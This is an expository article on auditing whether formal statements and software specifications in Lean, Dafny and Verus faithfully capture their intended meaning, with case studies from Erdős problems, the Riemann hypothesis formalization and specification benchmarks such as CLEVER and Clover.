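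*Ax-Prover* describes the disproof of a formal statement from the Numina collection about four different primes, each equal to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9. The primes can only be 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17, but the statement gives their sum as 190. The translator seems to have confused the primes with their digits, since 23, 41, 59 and 67 use each of those eight digits once and add up to 190. The paper calls the premises contradictory, but they hold for 2, 3, 5 and 7. If they were contradictory, the theorem would be vacuously true and could not have been disproved.

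Boris Alexeev found several errors by running Harmonic's prover Aristotle on Erdős problems. His *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a December 2025 post on the Xena blog, describes a formal version of Problem 480 that assumed *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this mistake. Problem 56 had a known counterexample with a parameter equal to 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with values around 2, because the stated conjecture omitted a hypothesis that readers had taken for granted.

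Proofs can also reveal an ambiguity in the source. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. For Problems 125 and 741(i), it found proofs in which "density" meant *natural density*, the limit of the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to a set. That limit may not exist. The team changed the statements to use lower density and upper density, which always exist, and the agent solved those versions too. An English translation with the word "density" would have matched the source in both cases.

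A prover's repeated failure may also be a sign that the statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false goals that survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites. A person then showed that the statements were wrong by building explicit counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a gap persists.

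Computing time and expense vary widely. In tests reported in *Formal Conjectures*, a short AlphaProof attempt took about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and a longer one took about 48 minutes. An agent that combined AlphaProof with a language model cost up to $100 per problem, and Tsoukalas's agent cost a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem.

Even repeated attempts can miss errors. AlphaProof made ten short and ten longer attempts on each of the 100 statements in the frozen set that Google DeepMind later audited. It disproved none of them, although the audit found four that were unprovable as stated. Statements that are slightly too weak but still difficult are even less likely to be noticed, because the prover fails on them just as it would on the intended problem.

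### Comparing with a second formalization

If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can check whether the new one is equivalent to it. But a direct check can reject a good translation because the prover fails to show that two differently written versions of the theorem are equivalent.

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks the trusted version into smaller theorems. For example, "*A* implies both *B* and *C*" becomes "*A* implies *B*" and "*A* implies *C*". The new version passes if it implies each smaller theorem and the smaller theorems together imply it. A version that leaves out *C* fails the first condition, and one that adds an extra conclusion fails the second.

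This method agreed with experts 98.8% of the time on translations by six AI systems, compared with 80.6% for a direct equivalence check. Preparing the smaller theorems and their proofs took about ten minutes per problem, not counting the work of writing the trusted version. The same set can test any number of translations.

Any true statement formally implies any other true statement, so passing the check is informative only because the connecting proofs are mostly short and written in advance. A single Lean command is enough for 77% of these proofs. The method also depends on the trusted version being right, and Han and colleagues had to withdraw one topology problem because its reference statement contained an error.

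### How *Formal Conjectures* uses these checks

Google DeepMind's collection combines most of these methods. AlphaProof runs on new submissions, and reviewers use language models to compare each one with its source. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve each submission. AlphaProof and other provers then regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results by hand mainly turns up misformalizations. Any result on an open problem leads to a manual check that the formal statement is faithful.

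The collection has 2,144 test statements, and 2,103 of them have proofs in the repository. Tests and other supporting results make up 81% of the statements from the integer-sequence encyclopedia and 19% of those from the Erdős problems. The first terms of a sequence are easy to calculate, while a definition about infinite graphs has fewer simple tests.

Contributors also formalize easier variants of an open problem. If a prover disproves a variant known to be true, the definitions are probably wrong. Formalizing a problem sometimes also leads to a correction in its original source. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed extra conditions, and its English version now includes them.

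### Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025, Alexeev gave Aristotle the formal statement of Problem 124 from Google DeepMind's collection and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced a short proof. The problem had been listed as open for almost 30 years.

The problem concerns different whole numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d*ᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ᵣ, where *a*ᵢ has only the digits 0 and 1 in base *d*ᵢ. For example, 20 = 12 + 1 + 7, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 1 is 1 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in base 7.

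Published accounts differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, which they call a misformalization that nobody had noticed. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use.

The two papers describe different faults. The extra hypothesis was a mistake in the Lean, and it did no harm, because a proof that ignores a hypothesis also proves the theorem without it. The easier formulation came from Erdős. In 1996, he and three co-authors published a harder version in which the sums cannot use 1, the zeroth power of each base. That version also requires the bases to have no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even. In 1997, Erdős restated the problem in two collections and allowed 1, which makes the problem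 much easier. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions as separate theorems.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, confirmed in a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős posed in at least one source. He added that the proof does not appear to apply to the harder version. Alexeev agrees that the 1996 problem still seems to be open.

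Calling the Lean statement a misformalization therefore goes too far. Apart from the harmless hypothesis, it matched the problem as Erdős wrote it in 1997. It would count as a misformalization only if Erdős had meant to repeat the harder version. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably did intend a different problem. Bloom considers this possible but speculative, and notes that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which suggests its authors may have overlooked it.

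Calling the 1997 version "weaker" is also slightly inaccurate. It follows from the harder version when the bases have no common factor, but it also covers bases that share one.

The statement would have passed a round-trip check, because its translation back into English would have matched the 1997 source. Only a comparison with the 1996 paper would have revealed the difference, and people had reason to look because the proof was surprisingly short.

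### An order of work

The cheapest checks should come first, so that nobody spends an hour reading a statement that a computer could have refuted in a minute.

1. **Run the mechanical checks.** Turn off the Lean setting that declares unknown names automatically, since it can turn a misspelt variable into a new one without warning. Run the static checkers, look for a contradiction in the hypotheses, and search for small counterexamples. Find an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, and prove test lemmas for any new definitions.
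2. **Write a blind informalization and compare it with the source.** This is the main check for missing conditions and wrong quantifiers, which may leave a statement that is consistent and even true.
3. **Try to prove and disprove the statement.** A few minutes of computing is reasonable for a benchmark exercise, and a few hundred dollars for a famous conjecture. If a trusted second formalization exists, test for equivalence at this stage as well.
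4. **Ask an expert in the subject to decide.** The expert should see the results of the earlier checks and, if there is a proof, an explanation of how it works. For an old problem, they should also look at the original publication.

A repaired statement goes back to the first step, because the repair may have introduced a new mistake. If someone later solves an open problem, the expert should check its statement again, especially carefully if the solution is short.

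## Theorems that rest on newly written definitions

Competition problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already has, such as primes, sums and finite sets. Research theorems are often about objects that no library covers, so the formalizer has to define them first. Translating such a theorem back into English checks almost nothing if the translation only repeats the names of those objects.

An old question in number theory is whether every perfect number is even. A number is perfect if its divisors other than itself add up to it, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. A formalizer might write:

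```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem T : ∀ n : ℕ, IsPerfect n → Even n := by
  sorry
```

The theorem translates as "every perfect number is even", which matches the question in the source. But `n.divisors` includes *n* itself, so 6 fails the definition because its divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The odd number 1 satisfies the definition, since its only divisor is 1. A prover could use 1 to disprove `T` immediately and appear to have answered the question. Only a translation of the definition, "the divisors of *n*, including *n* itself, add up to *n*", reveals the mistake.

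Sometimes a definition contains the whole statement of a theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. A theorem that states only `FermatsLastTheorem` translates as "Fermat's Last Theorem is true", but the claim as defined is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0.

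### How much there is to read

In August 2026, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten research results, with the theorem statements in separate files. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The 12 statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own.

The file on non-sofic groups has 3 definitions, and the one on spherical codes has 60. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about lattices, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. If every definition contained an error, and a reviewer had an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 3% for 3 definitions and 45% for 60. Most real definitions are correct, which lowers the risk, but it still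 grows with the number of definitions in the same way.

| Formalization | What defines the statement, beyond Mathlib | Size of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results | 55.6 KB, with 218 definitions | 20.6 MB of proofs |
| Carleson's theorem | 170 lines | About 35,600 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Over 250,000 lines imported by the statement's file |
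| Hodge conjecture, statement only | Over 10,000 lines of supporting code | No proof |

The figures for the last two rows come from Xena, which reports that nobody seems to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups in the classification. The post calls the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. A proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left one of these groups off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no one could prove it. It is not good evidence that the definitions let no extra groups in, because the theorem would still be true with a longer list, only weaker.

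Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. Their count does not separate concepts that Mathlib has from those it lacks, so it does not show how far this would reduce the 218.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to check a local definition. Kazhdan's property (T) is a condition on all the unitary representations of a group, which are ways for the group to act on a Hilbert space. OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same *universe* as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes. A translator would naturally write "every unitary representation" and so omit the restriction.

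Kallel and El Louadi leave experts to decide whether the restriction matters. It does not matter for groups without a topology, because a vector and its images under the group generate a representation small enough to have a copy in the group's own universe. Any representation that violated property (T) could therefore be replaced with a small one. But a reviewer can make that argument only after noticing the restriction.

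The same file gives a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, and within a day a critic objected that its groups lack a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way, but they still conclude that no one can settle the dispute by reading the statement. That seems wrong, because if the definition is right, the kernel has checked that the groups have the property. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that a separate pair of groups also disproves the conjecture. OpenAI's stronger result, an infinite family of such groups, has no independent confirmation of that kind.

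### Keeping the definitions in one place

Carleson's theorem is about when the Fourier series of a function converges to the function. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) describe a proof of a much more general version, in which spaces with a distance and a measure replace the real line. They put the main theorems, and every definition needed to state them, in one file of 170 lines. The comparator tool then confirms that the theorems in this file are the ones the project proves.

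One of these definitions concerns a measure μ that at most multiplies by a constant *A* when a ball's radius doubles:

```
∀ (x : X) r, μ (ball x (2 * r)) ≤ A * μ (ball x r)
```

The paper requires this for every radius greater than 0, but the Lean definition requires it for every real number *r*. A literal translation would include the phrase "including zero and negative numbers", and the reviewer would then check those cases. They are harmless, because a ball with such a radius is empty and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0.

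The file also shows why a theorem's name is not a reliable description of what it states. `classical_carleson` covers continuous periodic functions, while Carleson's 1966 theorem covers all square-integrable ones. Becker and colleagues state this restriction, but a translator who wrote "Carleson's theorem" would hide it.

### Two passes over each statement

The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, is that every closed, simply connected three-dimensional manifold is equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, describe how AI agents wrote about 3.2 million lines of Lean for it, mostly in a little over two weeks. Nobody could read all of that, so the team reviewed statements instead:

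1. The team divided the proof into about 90 milestones, each with a Lean statement and the definitions it needs.
2. In the first pass, reviewers compared the written definitions and statement with the mathematical sources and with the later steps that would use them.
3. In the second pass, they inspected the declaration that Lean had produced from the code, looking for parameters or assumptions that the code left implicit.
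4. If a shared statement had to change, a coordinator recorded the change and reopened the reviews that it affected. Agents could report a problem but could not change the statement themselves.

The second pass matters because Lean fills in much that the code omits. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`, which someone translating the written code would probably call "the seventh root of 12". Lean treats `1 / 7` as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the expression equals 1. Lean's filled-in version of the expression shows that the exponent is a natural number.

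Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors each pass caught, so there is no measure of how well the procedure works. But their final theorem is stated using only Mathlib's definitions, so an error in one of the project's own definitions could not have changed what the theorem means, though it might have wasted weeks of work.

Mickus and Petkevičius turn this observation into a rule about what to review. A theorem's *statement closure* is the statement as Lean interprets it, plus every definition it depends on from outside trusted libraries. The reviewer has to check everything in the closure but can ignore definitions and lemmas that appear only in the proof. For example, a proof can use the odd lemma that log(*x*/*x*) = 0 for every *x*, including 0, without making a faithful theorem unfaithful.

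They applied the rule to ten targets in a project on fast multiplication of whole numbers. The project's platform listed five as proved. Three of these were the full claims, and the other two covered only particular constants or finite tables. One person did the audit, so its reliability is unknown.

### What people and models caught in the *Annals* statements

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* offers better evidence about who finds which errors. Its team spent ten months formalizing the main results of 50 papers by hand. Reviewers then checked each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the original paper. In a few cases the original had left out a condition, so they asked its authors what they had meant.

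After that, the team ran three AI audits on each file, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol, then with Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statement and in any definitions behind it, and suggested testing the definitions on special cases and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. People reviewed everything the models reported.

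| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The paper lacked an assumption, and its theorem was false without it | 7 |
| The formalization contained a mistake | 11 |

The missing assumptions were nearly all trivial. One theorem bounds a probability threshold by an expression containing log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that measures a family of sets. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, because the threshold is greater than 0. Experts would take ℓ ≥ 2 for granted, but a model that tries ℓ = 1 finds the gap immediately.

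These results count against Kallel and El Louadi's view that only human experts can do this work. A person had to make the final decision in each case, but the models found errors in 11 statements that experienced reviewers had already passed. The paper does not report how many errors the reviewers had caught first, so the models and the reviewers cannot be compared directly.

The sample was also easy. The team rated all 207 papers from the period by how hard their main theorems would be to state. For 36 of the 50 statements it chose, Mathlib already had every definition needed, and none of the 50 came from the 74 papers with the two hardest ratings. If reviewers missed errors in 22% of statements built mostly from library concepts, they would probably miss more in statements with dozens of new definitions.

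### Matching a paper to its Lean code

A reviewer has to find the right Lean theorem before checking whether it is faithful. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved the conjecture itself.

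LeanTrail is a program that searches for such gaps. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, describe how it works:

1. It extracts every definition, lemma and theorem from the paper's LaTeX source, and every declaration from the Lean project.
2. For each item in the paper, it selects the 20 Lean declarations with the most similar wording and names.
3. A language model labels each of these as equivalent to the item, a partial match or no match.
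4. Separately, the program follows the chain of dependencies to see whether the proof relies on `sorry`. The model never sees the result.
5. Fixed rules combine the answers into one of five states: formalized, stated but not proved, partial, present only in the project's written plan, or missing.

In one project, the paper's first theorem requires a single constant *c* that works in every case. The Lean version introduces *c* after the set and the number it applies to, so *c* can depend on them. LeanTrail labelled this a partial match.

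The team tested the program on 98 items from three projects. It gave the right state for 91.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. However, half of the items were missing from the Lean code, and only 7 were fully formalized. Gemini recognized 86% of those 7, but 18% of the items it reported as formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol never reported an item as formalized when it wasn't, but it recognized only 52% of the 7.

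LeanTrail has a more serious limitation for theorems with new definitions, because the model is not given the bodies of declarations. The model does not need a theorem's body, which is only the proof, but a definition's body contains its meaning. For the faulty definition of a perfect number, the model would be told only that `IsPerfect` is a property of natural numbers, and could easily label it equivalent. LeanTrail is useful for finding which theorem to review, but the reviewer still has to read the definitions.

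### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Its main theorem has a one-word statement, `RiemannHypothesis`, which is the name of a definition in Mathlib. Clause by clause, the definition means:

| Lean | Literal translation |
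|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if Mathlib's zeta function is 0 at *s*, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is none of −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* differs from 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then *s* has real part 1/2. |

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The audit followed the four questions in Xena's post: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

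For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created con-leche, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical. Checking the name of the zeta function would not have been enough, because someone could alter Mathlib's function and keep the name.

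People had to answer the first question. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition, but do not describe how. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the zeta function and related *L*-functions to Mathlib, as they report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

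The condition *s* ≠ 1 came out of that earlier review. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version assigns it one. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the statement, Loeffler's first version did not have the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Without the condition, the formal hypothesis would have been false if Mathlib's value at 1 had been 0, since the real part of 1 is not 1/2. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

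At least one published English version, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, gives the statement as a claim about every zero except the negative even numbers. That is the right theorem, but someone who read only the English would not learn that the value at 1 needed checking.

Alpöge's release also proves four other theorems, three of them about Dirichlet *L*-functions, with statements that are not in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland checked the clauses by deleting or changing them one at a time and proving the effect in Lean. Without the exception for negative even numbers, for example, *s* = −2 is a counterexample. Two of the statements about *L*-functions cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0. Both would be false if they also covered zeros with real part equal to 0, because some *L*-functions have such zeros. This method gives a reviewer a reason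 for every clause, though it cannot reveal a clause that the formalizer forgot.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein also explains why the five theorems match what number theorists mean. The whole audit was quick because the main statement rests on definitions that specialists had written, corrected and used before anyone had a proof.

### Definitions first

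A reviewer who starts with the theorem has to take its terms on trust, and an error in a basic definition carries over into everything built on it. It is safer to start with the library and work upward:

1. **List the definitions.** Print the theorem as Lean understands it and find every definition in its statement closure. Put them in order, so that each comes after the ones it uses.
2. **Look up the library concepts.** Note any convention that differs from ordinary usage, as with Mathlib's `Ideal` and `Partition`.
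3. **Translate each new definition under a neutral name.** Make the translation blind, but let the translator use the translations already approved.
4. **Compare it with the source's definition, then test it.** Use test lemmas, including one for an object that it must reject.
5. **Translate the theorem last.** By then, each defined term has a meaning that the reviewer has checked, so the English can use the ordinary name.

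The definition of perfect numbers uses `n.divisors`, which includes *n* according to its library entry. The neutral translation is therefore "*D*(*n*) means that the divisors of *n*, including *n*, add up to *n*", which is false for 6 even though 6 is perfect. Replacing `divisors` with `properDivisors`, which leaves out *n*, fixes this. The new version correctly rejects 1 but accepts 0, because 0 has no proper divisors in Mathlib and their sum is therefore 0. Adding the condition *n* > 0 gives the definition that Mathlib already contains as `Nat.Perfect`, which a search of the library at the start would have found.

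The comparison should use the typeset source. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew an objection to one of OpenAI's proofs after they found that text extraction from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. The symbol means the probability of failure with the bar and the probability of success without it, so the error they had found was only in the extracted text.

Some definitions are too abstract to test on small examples. The Carleson team had no simple example for testing its general theorem, but it could derive the classical theorem from the general one. The classical statement uses only one definition from outside Mathlib. The derivation shows that the general theorem's hypotheses can hold and that its conclusion is strong enough to be useful. It would not reveal a definition that works for the real line but wrongly excludes other spaces.

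## Whether the method finds errors in software specifications

Like a proof checker, a program verifier cannot check whether the specification states what the programmer intended. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method's specification is called a *contract*. It consists mainly of a *precondition*, which the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the result must then satisfy. These correspond to a theorem's hypotheses and conclusion.

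Amster and colleagues included Dafny contracts in their *claimcheck* experiment. One method, `remove_front`, is supposed to remove the front element of an array *a* and return the rest as *c*. A faulty version of its contract reads:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The precondition, after `requires`, is that the array is not empty. The postcondition, after `ensures`, describes the result. Dafny numbers the elements from 0, and a slice such as `a[0..k]` stops just before position *k*. The contract therefore keeps everything except the *last* element. For the array 5, 6, 7, the result under the contract is 5, 6, but under the requirement it should be 6, 7. Replacing the slice with `a[1..]` fixes the contract.

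Dafny verifies this method if the code also drops the last element, because the verifier compares the code with the contract and never uses the English requirement.

The round trip caught the error. Without seeing the requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that *c* contains the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, and added in brackets "all elements except the last one". Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared this with the requirement and rejected the contract. The remark in brackets mattered because many readers would take "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" to include both ends, which is the whole array. A neutral name would have been safer than `remove_front`, which gave away the intended behaviour, although the translator followed the code.

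### Wrong specifications in published benchmarks

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises for models that write verified code in Lean. Each exercise has an English description and a human-written reference specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write new specifications from the English descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. If the agents thought a proof was impossible, they had to explain why.

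The audit found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications are arguably wrong. Another 13 are sound, but the English also allows a different reading. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

The table shows five of the faulty specifications. The last column is a judgment, since the audit did not include a round trip.

| Exercise | Fault in the reference specification | Would a literal English reading show it? |
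|---|---|---|
| Add up the digits of the largest prime in a list | It picks the smallest prime | Yes |
| Find the median of a list | For lists of even length, it averages the smallest and largest values | Yes, if the translator works out what the code computes |
| Remove the vowels from a text | Missing brackets allow an empty result for any text | Yes, if the translator follows Lean's parsing |
| Find the remainder of 2ⁿ on division by *p* | It says "*p* is positive and …" instead of "if *p* is positive, then …", so no result is acceptable when *p* is 0 | Only to a reader who notices the "and" |
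| Add up the character codes of a string's capital letters | Lean supplies "A" as the first character of an empty string, so the specification requires 0 = 65 | Only if the English gives the default value |

People can disagree about whether a specification is wrong. One exercise is to swap the case of every letter in a text, and the reference requires only that each output letter has the opposite case to the input letter in the same position. Sosso and colleagues list this among the 80 faults but elsewhere call it a defensible reading. That reading is hard to defend, because a program that turns "hello" into "WORLD" would satisfy it.

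In 48 of the 80 faulty specifications, the audit found a mistake in how the formalizer used Lean, such as a missing bracket or an unexpected default value. The most common mistake in the table, with 15 cases, was confusing "and" with "if". Claude's own specifications had different faults. In its first run, the agent found errors in 10 of the 161, and five of these lacked a condition that the English required. The sample is small and Claude was judging its own work, but if the pattern holds, missing conditions will matter more as models write more of the specifications, and a clause-by-clause comparison is well suited to finding them.

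The vericoding benchmark has the same problem as CLEVER. It contains specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. According to Amster and colleagues, its developers checked specifications by hand and judged more than a quarter of them flawed, with roughly one in ten too weak and another one in six a poor translation of the task.

### Round trips on Dafny contracts

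*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used a round trip to check Dafny contracts. GPT-4 described each contract in English without seeing the original description, then decided in a separate call whether the two descriptions matched. The test set contained 60 textbook programs and four deliberately faulty versions of each.

The check accepted all 60 correct contracts. It was much less reliable on the faulty versions:

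| Faulty part | Rejected in a single run | Rejected in all of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 42 of 60 (70%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Contract, made weaker | 24 of 60 (40%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Contract and description, both made weaker | 24 of 60 (40%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Contract and code | 42 of 60 (70%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The paper prints "60%" beside two of the single-run counts of 24 out of 60, which is 40%. In the third row, if the contract and the description became weaker in the same way, they may still agree, and a round trip should accept them.

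The weakened contracts in the second row are the most worrying, because a verifier would accept a wrong program that met them. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or extra information unless the two descriptions contradicted each other, and weakening a contract removes information without creating a contradiction. The last column shows the danger of repeated attempts, because a faulty contract needed to pass only once. The 128 translations per problem in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* carry the same danger.

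Another of Clover's checks worked in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the English, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the original. In a single run, this check rejected all 60 weakened contracts, but also 9 of the 60 correct ones. Dai, Liu and colleagues extend this idea in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026). A model formalizes the requirement in two deliberately different languages, and a solver compares the results.

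Clover's six checks together rejected every faulty version, but they accepted only 45 of the 60 correct programs in a single run and 52 with ten runs. They also found real mistakes in a set of Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python. Clover could handle 33 of these and rejected 9. Six of the 9 were wrong. In five, the description contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth, the postcondition was too weak.

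GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so Clover's detection rates are mainly of historical interest. Amster and colleagues used Clover's programs for a more careful test with newer models. Their Dafny set has 362 pairs of a requirement and a contract:

- 62 are originals.
- 118 have a rewritten contract that Dafny proved equivalent to the original.
- 182 have a planted fault, in the requirement, in the contract, or in both the contract and the code.

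Dafny verifies the code in all 182 faulty cases, so verification alone would have caught none of them. The models were given the contract but not the code, which might have revealed what the programmer intended. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Macro recall | Faithful contracts accepted | Defect recall | False alarms (of 180) | Missed defects (of 182) |
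|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed direct judge | 88.9 | 85.6% | 92.3% | 26 | 14 |
| Round trip | 93.1 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 15 | 10 |

On Lean, the round trip had raised fewer false alarms than the informed judge but missed more defects. On Dafny, it raised fewer false alarms and also caught four more defects. Four is too small a lead to mean much, but the overall improvement is probably real. The round trip corrected 24 of the judge's mistakes and made 9 new ones, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.014).

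As with theorem statements, the round trip lost its advantage with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a macro recall of 95.6 as an informed direct judge and 95.3 in a round trip where it could also see the contract. The contracts are short textbook examples with planted faults, so the detection rates are probably higher than on real software.

### Errors that appear when the code runs

A specification can sometimes be tested on examples, which may reveal an error that doesn't show in its English version. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that translates English statements about Java methods into assertions, which are conditions that a program can check while it runs. Monty both tests the assertions on examples and translates them back into English.

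Monty first has a model write several candidate assertions. A model then describes each one in English and compares the description with the original statement. It checks whether every clause in each text has a match in the other and gives a score from 0 to 1. Separately, Monty runs each assertion on automatically generated inputs.

One Java method inserts an element into a list. The English statement is that if the index is valid, the value at that index afterwards will be the inserted element. Two of the candidates show what each check contributes:

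- One candidate required the index to be *less than* the length of the list. This excludes inserting an element at the end, which is allowed. The comparison noticed the difference and gave a score of 0.525, below the cutoff of 0.6.
- Another candidate got a perfect score of 1.0, because its English description matched the statement. But its equality test raised an error when the inserted element was `null`, Java's value for "no object". The word "equals" gave no hint of this, and only running the assertion revealed it.

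With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, Monty raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on a second. These gains can't be credited to the round trip alone, because Monty also used the test runs and asked a simulated user, who knew the correct assertion, to choose between candidates. However, Liu and colleagues report that the clause-by-clause comparison appeared to work better than the other ways they tried of scoring the match.

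Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications on a larger scale in *Verus-SpecGym*. They had models write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. They then compiled the specifications into programs that accept or reject particular inputs and outputs. Many of the test cases came from contestants who had designed inputs to break one another's solutions.

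A faithful specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but also rejected everything they should on only 57.8%. Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Of 187 problems the model specified incorrectly, it could solve 153 in Python.

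The team also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications directly. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 failed at least one test. The judge accepted 49 of these, or 26%. It rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test, though some of those 26 may contain errors the tests missed. A different model might have judged better, since a model judging its own work could repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

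The experiment did not include a round trip, but some of the errors look easy to find in an English translation. One problem is to split a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. The postcondition the model wrote requires only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. A literal translation would say "not both even", which plainly differs from the condition in the problem.

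Another problem is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of *P*²/*S*, where *P* is the perimeter and *S* the area. The model defined a helper function that compares two rectangles by this value, but the postcondition never uses it and so accepts any rectangle that the sticks can form. The English translation would reveal this only if the translator did not assume that the postcondition used the helper.

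Execution has a clearer advantage over translation when a specification is long. For one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers. An accurate English version would be hard to follow too, but a single test with a known correct answer exposes the error.

### How good a guide mathematics is

Most experiments with round trips use theorem statements, so it matters which of their findings also apply to software.

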